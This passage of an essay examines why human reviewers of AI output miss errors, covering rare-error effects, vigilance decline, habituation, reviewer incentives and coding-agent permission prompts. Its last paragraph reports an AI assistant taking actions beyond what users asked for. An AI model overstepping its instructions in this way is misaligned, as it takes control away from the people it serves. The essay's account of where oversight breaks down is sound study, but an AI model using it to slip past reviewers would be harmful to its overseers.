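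The mammogram study fits this pattern less well. The radiologists wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. With these rates, the formulas for d′ and c give a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which is the expected shift. But d′ also falls, from about 1.79 in the laboratory to 1.37 in the clinic. The fall may be due to chance, since the study had 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, or it may come from the other differences between the settings.

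When targets are very common, the criterion shifts toward answering "present". In a simulated baggage search where 98% of bags contained a target, observers raised more false alarms, according to an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). They didn't answer "present" any faster, although it was nearly always the right answer, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

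A leading account holds that observers adjust both how much evidence they need before calling an item a target and how long they search before giving up. A reviewer of an accurate AI may therefore object less readily and stop looking sooner. Some misses are slips, in which an observer who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times presses it again too quickly and would correct the answer if allowed to.

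Attention may matter more than the pooled results suggest. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets at prevalences of 10% and 50%, and attributed most of the misses at 10% to mind wandering. Lapses of attention can look like a change of criterion. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong cases and rejects 10% of right ones, so that her sensitivity (d′) is 2.56 and her criterion (c) is 0. If she then approves a quarter of the files unread, she catches 67.5% and rejects 7.5%. Her d′ falls to 1.89 and her c rises to 0.49, so she appears more reluctant to object, although she judges the files she reads as before. Lapses on this scale should still reduce sensitivity noticeably, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable reduction.

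In the pooled studies, the criterion also shifted more when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because each confirmation that nothing was there taught them that targets are rare. In an experiment on comparing faces, a task similar to comparing receipts at Desk B, people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widen the rare category to include milder examples. A reviewer who never sees a wrong total might likewise begin to object to smudged receipts.

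Few reviewers of AI output get feedback on every case, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may overstate the effect for them. But the radiologists in the clinic had partial feedback at best and still missed 30% of the cancers.

There is also little evidence at the error rates that matter most for a good AI. Most of the pooled studies used prevalences between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. The average of 1.80 may also be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and Caruso and colleagues could obtain data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

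*The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, did examine lower rates, using millions of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The 1% and 0.15% thresholds apply to each kind of item, which can be far rarer than targets overall. An AI that is wrong in 5% of cases may confuse two people with the same name in only one case in 1,000, and a reviewer may catch its common mistakes but miss that one.

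### Approving everything at one error in 500

When the AI errs in one case out of 500, a reviewer who approves every case without reading it is right 99.8% of the time. At the same error rate, the careful reviewer from the welfare office would be right about 90% of the time, and only one in 84 of her objections would be correct.

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a reviewer who does look. If p is the prevalence, she should object when

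Under all three conditions, the rarer AI errors are, the stronger the evidence a reviewer needs to justify flagging an output as wrong. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, flagging the output minimizes expected cost when P(evidence | AI wrong) / P(evidence | AI right) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss). As p falls, the right-hand side rises, unless a miss becomes proportionally more costly relative to a false alarm.

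If one case in 500 is wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should reject a case only when the evidence is more than 499 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. The careful reviewer, with a d′ of 1.53, would almost never see evidence that strong, and by this rule she would catch about one wrong case in 2,000. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed about 5, and she would catch 39% of the errors while rejecting 3.5% of the correct cases.

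Some reluctance to report rare things is therefore sensible. Evans and colleagues give the example of flying saucers, which people are usually wise not to report. The radiologists and screeners may be applying the same habit to work where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

When errors are rare, checking for them can take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a financial brief that takes 27 minutes to check fully, where a missed error loses 10 hours, or 600 minutes. The check saves time on average only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. At one error in 500, it would take 27 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 1.2 minutes.

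Under this rule, assuming that a check finds every error, checking is worthwhile if an error does harm equivalent to more than 500 times the working time a check takes. That is about 6 hours of work at Desk B, 17 hours at Desk C and 125 hours at Desk A. A wrong total on a lunch receipt probably does less than six hours' worth of harm, so approving receipts unread may be a reasonable policy. Freezing an innocent customer's account could easily do harm worth more than 125 hours of an investigator's time, especially if the customer misses a rent payment.

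This reasoning fails if the estimate of the error rate comes from the reviewer's own approvals. A reviewer who has approved 5,000 cases unread and heard no complaints has learned very little about the AI, and she will not notice if an update raises its error rate to one in 50. Genuine checks also have to be numerous. If competent checkers find no errors in n cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so it takes about 1,500 clean checks to support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 500. If the checkers catch only 60% of errors, it takes about 2,500.

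An average error rate can also hide the cases that need attention. Suppose all the errors at Desk B fall among receipts in foreign languages, which make up 4% of the total. The AI is then wrong on one in 20 of those receipts and on none of the others. A reviewer who approves a foreign receipt because "the AI is right 499 times in 500" has ignored the receipt's language, which she could see at a glance.

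Skipping a check saves the reviewer time, but a missed error harms the customer with the frozen account. A reviewer who considers only her own time will stop checking far too early, which is neglect even if her estimate of the error rate is right.

A mandate for human review creates a duty that the arithmetic doesn't include. A loan applicant with a right to human review is owed an examination of her own application, however well the software does on average. An organisation that concludes checking isn't worthwhile can argue for dropping the requirement or for reviewing only some cases. If it instead keeps a reviewer who signs without reading, it misleads applicants into thinking someone examined their applications. Such a review is nominal even if the inference that the AI is probably right is sound.

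### Paying someone to keep looking

An organisation that wants every case examined must give its reviewers a reason to examine them all. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton summary for managers written with the help of generative AI.

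*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models the same problem. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost to her of c(e). If the AI is wrong, she detects and corrects the error with probability q(e), which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. If she misses the error, the wrong output goes through.

In a simple version, the employer pays a bonus B whenever the final output is right. With no effort, the reviewer earns it with probability 1 − p, because the AI is usually right without her. Effort raises that probability by p × q(e), so she makes the effort only if

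B ≥ c(e) / [p × q(e)].

The bonus for a correct final output that would make checking worthwhile is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. Suppose a proper check takes effort the reviewer values at €1 and finds 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, the bonus must be at least €33. At one in 500 it must be €833, and at one in 5,000 more than €8,000. The employer would also pay it on nearly every case, since nearly every output is right. A fine for each error that gets through would have to be just as large, and it would also fall on a reviewer who had looked carefully and missed the problem.

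Bastani and Cachon derive the rising cost of sustaining reviewers' effort under certain payment schemes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* generalises the result, proving that whenever pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Wharton lists three responses that could then be rational for a company: adopting advanced AI later or less widely, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. An AI with predictable weaknesses would also make oversight cheaper, because reviewers could concentrate on the cases it handles badly.

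Economists had already modelled part of this problem. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) describe an organisation that weighs the AI's better choices against the need to keep its human decision-maker motivated to learn about the case. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is. In the formula above, effort depends on the reviewer's estimate of p, so a reviewer who thinks the AI errs once in 5,000 cases will not respond to a bonus calculated for one error in 500.

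The result depends on what the employer can observe. An employer that can see only whether the output was right has to pay for accuracy that the AI mostly supplies. If it can see that a reviewer opened the file and compared the documents, it can pay for that work directly, whatever the error rate. Planted errors also weaken the paradox by raising the share of wrong cases the reviewer faces.

The model also assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort. Wharton's summary claims that professional norms cannot sustain attention by themselves when the AI rarely fails, but a model of contracts can't establish this claim about people. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a smaller effect among motivated searchers, which is some experimental evidence that motivation other than pay helps.

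The low-prevalence experiments show a different failure. In the model, the reviewer knowingly doesn't look because she has decided it isn't worth it. The radiologists in Boston did read the mammograms, which they believed came from real patients, and still missed cancers that they or their colleagues could see in the laboratory. A larger bonus might persuade a reviewer to open the file, but it would not necessarily make her more willing to believe that something in it is wrong.

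### From visual search to checking an AI

In visual search, the observer knows what the target looks like and has to find it herself. A reviewer of an AI is given an answer and may not know what form an error would take. The answer gives her a reason to agree beyond the rarity of errors, so the effect could be larger in AI review than in the laboratory. It could also be smaller, because reviewers rarely receive feedback on each case.

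A test would vary how often an AI errs and count how many errors people catch. The closest recent studies each change part of that design. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) varied how many images an AI got wrong, and participants rated the AI lower when misses were more frequent. Reviewers evidently notice the error rate, but the study measured their opinion of the AI, not how many of its mistakes they caught.

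*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how common the target was in material judged by people who label data for AI systems. Misses fell and false alarms rose as the target became more common, as in the classic experiments. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, and combining more people's judgments did not reduce the misses. This makes sense, because if each labeller is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too. The labellers were judging raw material, though, and had no AI answer to accept or reject.

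In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients did have an answer to check. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They did worse than the radiologists, but without a comparison at another error rate, we can't tell how much of the failure came from rarity.

*Counting the Bandages* varied the error rate directly, but its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking financial briefs drafted by AI. When told the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted.

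Similarly, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, together with its prediction. Putting in less effort is sensible if confident predictions are in fact wrong less often, but if the AI is confidently wrong, the same reviewers would relax on the cases where they are needed.

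## Underload: too little to do

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to look carefully, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments, first published in 1948, began the laboratory study of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

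### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simplified radar display. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The observer had to report each double jump. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were twelve in 20 minutes, which is about one movement in 100, or one every 100 seconds on average.

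In Mackworth's two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later experiments with many other tasks produced a similar curve. According to the National Academies, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Signals were as common at the end of Mackworth's watch as at the start, so their rarity alone cannot explain the decline, although observers may need time to learn how rare they are.

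The curve describes groups. In their review of the field, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note that individuals rarely follow it closely. An employer therefore cannot use it to predict exactly when a particular reviewer will begin to miss things.

Mackworth also varied the watch. Observers who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Others were told to expect a telephone message during the watch, which made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Telling another group beforehand to be especially alert during a coming danger period had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) therefore credit the interruption rather than the encouragement. The rise in detection also shows that observers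 could still see the double jumps after an hour.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what declines. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the missed signals to a stricter response criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. The National Academies conclude that the criterion is often responsible and that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come fast or the observer must hold information in memory.

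A watcher may also stop paying attention by looking away, daydreaming or falling asleep. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses can look in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, as can a reviewer's unread files.

### Rival explanations

Underload theories attribute the decline to a task that gives the watcher too little to do. According to the mindlessness account, the work is so repetitive that she gradually stops thinking about it and does it automatically. The mind-wandering account adds that her attention moves to her own thoughts, such as what to cook for dinner.

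The resource-depletion account starts from the opposite premise, that watching is demanding. Having to judge every event, however dull, uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can replenish it. Some researchers identify the resource with the brain's energy stores, including glycogen, a form of stored sugar. Others have found that blood flow in the brain slowed as performance declined.

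The physical evidence for depletion is disputed. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, argue that the brain's energy use stays nearly constant whether or not a person is doing a task, and that local blood flow changes by 5% at most. If so, an hour of watching would use little extra energy. A defender of the depletion account could reply that glycogen allows short recoveries even when energy is low, which might explain the telephone message.

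The resource-control account, which Thomson and colleagues proposed to reconcile these theories, holds that the total resource stays constant. The mind drifts towards its own concerns by default, and the watcher has to exert control to keep it on the task. This control weakens with time. If R is the total resource, D the amount the task needs, and W(t) the amount that unrelated thoughts take after t minutes, performance suffers once

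D > R − W(t).

Suppose R is 10 units and unrelated thoughts take up one more unit every ten minutes. Performance on a task that needs 8 units begins to suffer after 20 minutes, but performance on a task that needs 4 holds up for an hour. People can therefore daydream for a while during an easy task without doing it worse.

This account is weakest in explaining why control should decline if the resource does not. One suggestion is that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how rarely a signal comes. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) found in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* that vigilance and executive control declined together. But Hemmerich and colleagues, in their review, describe the correlation as relatively small and cite another study in which control did not decline.

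The opportunity-cost model attributes the decline to motivation. A person continually weighs, mostly without noticing, the benefits of continuing against those of doing something else. As the watch goes on, the alternatives become more attractive. Rewards should therefore help, and they do, though in one experiment they helped only briefly.

The ergonomists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed instead that attentional capacity itself shrinks when a task is undemanding and grows again when the task becomes more demanding. On this view, an underloaded person has less attention to give even when she tries her best. A sudden emergency is then especially dangerous because it may require more capacity than she has at that moment.

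These accounts give different answers to a practical question, whether giving the watcher more to do would help.

| Explanation | Effect of raising demand | Unrelated thoughts as time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mindlessness and mind-wandering | Smaller loss, if the extra work is engaging | More |
| Resource depletion | Larger loss | Fewer |
| Resource control | Larger loss, because less of the resource is spare | More |
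| Opportunity cost | Depends on whether the work becomes more worthwhile | More |
| Shrinking capacity | Smaller loss, up to the person's normal limit | No clear prediction |

Writers disagree about the entry for mindlessness. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, read the theory as predicting that the loss stays the same or grows when demand rises, and shrinks only when engagement rises. Others expect more demand to help. Both readings predict a smaller loss if the added work is interesting, but a harder version of the same dull task could make the watcher worse off.

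Unrelated thoughts become more frequent during a watch, which is evidence against a simple depletion theory. The evidence on task demand is less clear. In an experiment that the National Academies describe, Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal. Adams and his associates gave observers between 6 and 36 sources to monitor for several hours and found little or no decline, though the observers missed many signals throughout.

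Observers perform worse, and their performance usually declines more over time, when the background events they must inspect come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. An observer who inspects 30 events a minute is busier than one who inspects five, yet performs worse. This also counts against the view that having too little to do is to blame.

### The inverted U

A common compromise holds that performance is best at a moderate load and worse on either side, an upside-down U usually traced to Yerkes and Dodson's work on stress and performance. Loeb and his co-workers found something similar in watch-keeping. Extra mental demand helped up to a rather low optimum, beyond which the decline returned.

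The clearest recent support comes from an experiment by Fernando Luna's group, which Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, describe and then try to repeat. Participants saw the same stream of displays in every condition, but the number of things they had to respond to differed:

- in the single task, they responded only when the central arrow in a row was clearly out of line;
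- in the dual task, they also stopped an occasional countdown as fast as possible;
- in the triple task, they also reported which way the central arrow pointed on all the ordinary displays.

In Luna's experiment, detection of the misplaced arrow declined under the single and triple tasks but not under the dual task, as the inverted U predicts.

Hemmerich's team did not find this result when they repeated the study. They gave 120 people either the single or the dual task and compared them with 120 people who had done the triple task in earlier studies. Half of each group received a weak electric current through the scalp as a possible countermeasure, and the other half received a sham version. Detection declined under both the single and the dual task, with no detectable difference between them. It declined most under the triple task, where participants also started lower, detecting 82% of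 targets compared with 94% and 96% under the other two tasks.

The researchers had preregistered their prediction of no decline in the dual task, so its failure is informative. They suggest that the two easier tasks may have been too similar. That is possible, but this explanation also shows how flexible the inverted U is. Unless researchers specify in advance which load counts as moderate, they can fit any result to the curve. The comparison with the triple task is weaker than the comparison between the two easier tasks because it uses participants from different studies.

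The single task also does not resemble a job with little to do. A new display appeared about every four seconds, and one in five called for a response. The reviewer at Desk A, who checks twelve proposed account freezes a night, waits 40 minutes on average between cases. The experiment compares three levels of busyness, all far above hers.

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) combined target detection with a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. Its results support the overload, underload and opportunity-cost models together. Several causes may well operate at once, but results that fit three rival models give little guidance on whether to add work or remove it.

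### Why watching feels like work

People usually describe vigilance tasks as tiring and stressful. Early underload theories, which attributed the decline in performance over time to low arousal, could not explain why such undemanding tasks would be hard.

Four theories explain, in different ways, how a job can require hardly any action and still require a great deal of self-control. Depletion theory treats continuous judgement as work. On the mindlessness account, a watcher has to return repeatedly from an absent to an attentive state, and this takes effort. On the resource-control view, she has to hold back her own thoughts for the whole watch. The opportunity-cost model attributes the feeling of effort to forgoing something better.

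A safety driver who has almost nothing to do may still finish her shift exhausted, and her employer may think her complaint is an excuse.

Drivers who supervise a partially automated car, which steers and keeps its distance, often rate their workload lower than after driving themselves (McWilliams and Ward, 2021, *Underload on the Road*), but this does not show that supervising is easy. The usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, combines ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. Suppose automation lowers physical demand and time pressure by six points each and raises effort by four. The simple average of the six ratings still falls by 1.3 points, although the driver is trying harder. Manual driving is also demanding, so supervising can score lower and still be hard work.

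### Passive and active fatigue

Researchers distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring with too little stimulation, from active fatigue, which comes from sustained mental load. Passive fatigue belongs on the left side of the inverted U and active fatigue on the right.

McWilliams and Ward describe passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by a task that demands little, whereas Chong and Baldwin describe it as low arousal and trace it to the brain's continual assessment of whether a task is worth doing. As the task's rewards become predictable and its drawbacks grow, the locus coeruleus, a small centre in the brainstem, changes its activity. Attention then broadens, and unrelated thoughts and sights compete more easily with the task.

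In Mackworth's experiment, the observers improved immediately after a phone call, without any rest. In ISO's terms, this looks more like a fatigue-like state than mental fatigue. Improvement after a half-hour break does not show which state was present, because the break provides both rest and a change of task.

Chong and Baldwin treat sleep-related fatigue separately, because it depends on the body clock and on how long a person has been awake. If the night reviewer at Desk A is drowsy at four in the morning, the empty queue may be only part of the cause, and a busier queue would not remove the sleep-related part.

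### Supervising a car that drives itself

Partially automated cars provide the most direct evidence on people who supervise a machine that usually works. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one such car on public roads, in which drivers had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

Their review covers 20 papers, of which 18 used driving simulators and two used real roads. The studies had between 10 and 184 participants, and the longest drive lasted an hour. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself along a quiet motorway until it fails to detect an obstacle or hands back control, and the researchers measure how quickly the driver brakes or steers. Drivers commonly respond more slowly the longer they have been supervising, and more slowly than people who have been driving manually.

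Nine of the papers staged only one such failure. A single failure surprises the driver, as a real one would, but it yields very little data per driver, so researchers need large groups or additional measures. In one study, 184 participants each drove for 35 minutes, either without automation or with the option of using it. Drivers reported less engagement after the drive than before, and the drop was significantly larger when they used the automation. Because using it was optional, some of the difference may reflect which drivers chose to.

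Chong and Baldwin describe a simulator study in which Körber and colleagues measured drivers' pupils while the car controlled its own speed and steering. The pupils became steadily smaller, which suggests falling arousal. By the end, drivers reported more mind-wandering and showed a general trend toward slower reactions to unusual sounds.

These experiments probably understate the problem on the road in two ways. No simulated drive lasted as long as the usual gap between real interventions, so participants met failures sooner than most drivers would. McWilliams and Ward also excluded studies in which drivers did other things, to isolate underload, although people in partially automated cars are more likely to pick up a phone. Their criteria would have excluded the safety driver at Tempe, who was watching a television show.

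### Hancock's objection

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. He attributes the decline to the imposed watch. When an experimenter makes someone stare at a pointer for two hours, he thinks the resulting failure reflects that arrangement more than it reflects human attention.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply in their review that similar failures occur outside the laboratory, in realistic automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a recent review of occupational studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes among groups including air traffic controllers, nuclear operators and lifeguards. Experience reduced the decline among lifeguards but did not eliminate it.

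Sharpe and colleagues also read too much into the effect sizes when they claim that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance because partial eta squared often exceeded 0.70. Partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis attributes to other causes, which in a study that tests the same people repeatedly usually includes stable differences between them. It can therefore be very high even if time on task explains a modest part of the overall variation.

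The reply shows that the decrement also occurs outside laboratories, but it does not refute Hancock's claim about the cause, since the air force, the car maker and the power station also impose the watch. Testing that claim would require comparing people who watch something by choice with people who watch the same thing under orders. Motivation seems to matter somewhat, and in one study radiologists reading mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time. If Hancock is right, mandated reviewers are poorly placed to stay attentive, because a rule determines what they look at and their employer decides for how long.

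### From watching to approving

Sharpe and colleagues warn that AI turns active detection into passive oversight, the role that suits human attention least, and that people will disengage further as the AI becomes more reliable. Their examples include anomaly detection in intensive care and AI-assisted radiology. The warning fits intensive care better, because a nurse waiting for an alarm is watching passively, whereas a radiologist who has to report on every scan still opens each one.

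The reviewer at Desk A differs from Mackworth's observers in a similar way. A double jump lasted a moment, and an observer who missed it could not go back. Silence counted as "no signal". A proposal to freeze an account stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a lapse of attention when it arrives delays her decision but doesn't make it wrong. Its arrival also interrupts her, like the telephone message, and may make her more alert. She then has 15 minutes of varied work. The clock test is therefore only weak evidence that she will misjudge the case.

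Underload gives much stronger grounds for concern if silence counts as approval. Suppose the bank changes the rule so that the software freezes each account after ten minutes unless the reviewer objects. The cases, the error rate and her utilisation stay the same, but a lapse now lets a wrong decision through. The same is true for someone who watches an AI agent and has the power to stop it, and for the overseer required by the EU's AI Act, who must be able to interrupt a system in use.

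Even when every case needs a signature, long idle periods may affect how a reviewer begins a review. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, the ability to pick out rare signals that need a specific response, from arousal vigilance, the ability to react quickly to anything. A reviewer needs arousal vigilance to notice that a proposal has arrived and executive vigilance to see that something in it is wrong. In the 2024 experiment by Hemmerich and colleagues, reactions to the countdown also became more variable with time. If Young and Stanton are right, a reviewer who has waited 90 minutes also has less capacity when a difficult case appears. The driving studies cannot confirm this, because they measure responses within seconds, not the quality of a 15-minute investigation.

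Under the opportunity-cost model, review may become nominal for a more ordinary reason. With five idle hours a night, the reviewer will probably find something else to do, such as watching a film. Investigating a proposal properly would then take her away from the film for 15 minutes, while approving it would take ten seconds. She has ample time and is wide awake, but the film is more interesting than the proposal, and she knows that nearly all of the proposals are right.

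A second reviewer on the same shift might not help as much as the bank expects. Sharpe and colleagues point out that when several people monitor alongside an AI, each may assume that a colleague or the system will catch a failure, though they acknowledge very little research on this. At Desk A, a second person would also cut each reviewer's cases from twelve a night to six.

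## Monotony: the same check many times

Too little work cannot explain a failure at Desk B, where the reviewer compares 480 receipts a shift. If she stops judging them, she still delivers all 480 verdicts on time.

To really check a receipt, a reviewer has to be willing to begin, then look at the two totals, compare them, and answer according to what she found. Repetition can remove any of the steps before the answer, and the record will look the same.

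### Where the examination drops out

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. On her first day, the two totals on the screen draw the reviewer's eye. After a few thousand harmless repetitions they no longer do, so she faces the screen but takes in too little to compare them. Unlike tiredness, which weakens responses to everything, habituation is specific to the repeated stimulus, and the response recovers when that stimulus changes.

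When approval becomes automatic, the reviewer presses the key before comparing the totals. They have approved this screen so often that seeing it is enough to trigger the keypress. They may read both totals correctly and realise half a second too late that the totals differ. Psychologists deliberately produce this state with the Sustained Attention to Response Task, which Hemmerich and colleagues list among the common tests of vigilance. Participants respond to nearly every item and have to hold back when a rare target appears, and the typical error is to respond anyway. An approval queue has the same structure, because catching an error means withholding the usual keypress. In Mackworth's clock test, by contrast, observers did nothing most of the time and had to act when they saw a signal.

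A mistake may break the habit, but perhaps not for long. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors described slipping back into clicking through clinical alerts.

With carry-over, the reviewer looks and compares, but the examination fails at the judgment because earlier cases influence her verdict on this one. Studies in other fields have found this influence in two directions. Manassi and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, found that radiologists judged simulated lesions to be more like the ones they had just seen than they were. At Desk B, this would make a smudged 8 look like the 3 the reviewer expects. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found the opposite effect in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*. American asylum judges, loan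 officers and baseball umpires were all somewhat more likely to decide the opposite way from their previous case, whatever the merits, apparently because they felt that a streak ought to end.

The asylum judges and umpires faced cases that could easily go either way, so three identical verdicts in a row might have seemed suspicious to them. A reviewer who knows that the software is nearly always right would not be suspicious even after 300 approvals in a row. The greater danger for her therefore seems to be leaning towards her last verdict, though neither study tested people checking an AI.

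Satiation makes people unwilling to repeat a task they can still do. In the 1920s, the psychologist Anitra Karsten asked people in Berlin to repeat simple tasks, such as drawing pencil strokes, until they couldn't bear to continue. According to Ellen Langer's *Mindfulness* (1989), one woman said she was too tired to lift her arm for another mark, then lifted it to tidy her hair. Similarly, a satiated reviewer could easily compare the next two totals but is no longer willing to.

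These processes can operate together, and a reviewer may not know which one affects her. They also differ from a reasoned decision not to check, which a reviewer could reverse if the error rate changed. A habituated reviewer has made no such decision, and she might sincerely report that she checks everything.

### Repeated security warnings

The clearest experiments on habituation come from computer security, because browsers and phones show people the same warnings again and again. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned participants' brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling after that. Participants habituated substantially less to "polymorphic" warnings, which the researchers designed to change appearance each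 time. In a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements, participants also habituated less to the polymorphic warnings.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two later, longer studies by many of the same researchers. The first combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and recovered at least partly between days. In the second, a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less and less, but those who saw varied warnings became less careful much more slowly and still heeded most of them at the end.

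Changing how a warning looks helps to separate habituation from learning. Someone who has learned from experience that app warnings are usually harmless has no reason to change her mind because a warning has a new colour. If she pays more attention to it anyway, she cannot have neglected the earlier warnings only because she judged the risk to be low.

Brain activity is weaker evidence than behaviour. The visual system responds more strongly to any new picture, whether or not the viewer understands it, so a stronger response to a redesigned warning does not show that anyone considered its content. The field experiment avoids this problem because it measured what people did.

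Habituation recovers only partly overnight. Sleep removes tiredness, but the reviewer at Desk B may start Thursday with some of the habituation she built up from Monday to Wednesday.

A warning still differs from a routine approval prompt. It appears because something may be wrong, and a person who heeds it has to give up what she was about to do. Approval prompts also appear before ordinary actions, so a reviewer learns much less from seeing one.

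### Approving a coding agent's actions

Software developers who work with AI coding agents now get permission requests all day. An agent stops mid-task to ask whether it can run a command or change a file, and the developer allows or refuses the request. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

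Like a low override rate, these figures do not prove carelessness, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the same people can be demanding when they have something substantial to read. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors.

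The company therefore also tested whether reviewers would refuse a command known to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

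The 5% is hardly more than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject. The two figures come from different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that late in a session a tester's verdict barely depended on whether the command was dangerous, which makes the review nominal. Either the testers no longer read the prompt or they clicked before they had understood it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

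About 83% of the testers who met the dangerous command near the start approved it, before the session's repetition could have had much effect. Some may already have had a habit of approving things from years of clicking through dialogue boxes. Others may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Repetition during the session can explain why the share who didn't approve the command fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it was only 17% at the start.

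Even the fall may have another cause, because sessions with more than 50 prompts may have included more of the testers who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check by default. The large number of testers makes chance an unlikely explanation, but outside researchers have not yet repeated the test.

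A smaller experiment suggests that people approve too readily even without a long run of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. The day contained 18 actions and took about 15 minutes, which left little opportunity for habituation. One group approved or denied each action, another left most decisions to the assistant, and a third set standing rules in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that most of the actions that exceeded what the user had asked for went through with a person's explicit approval.

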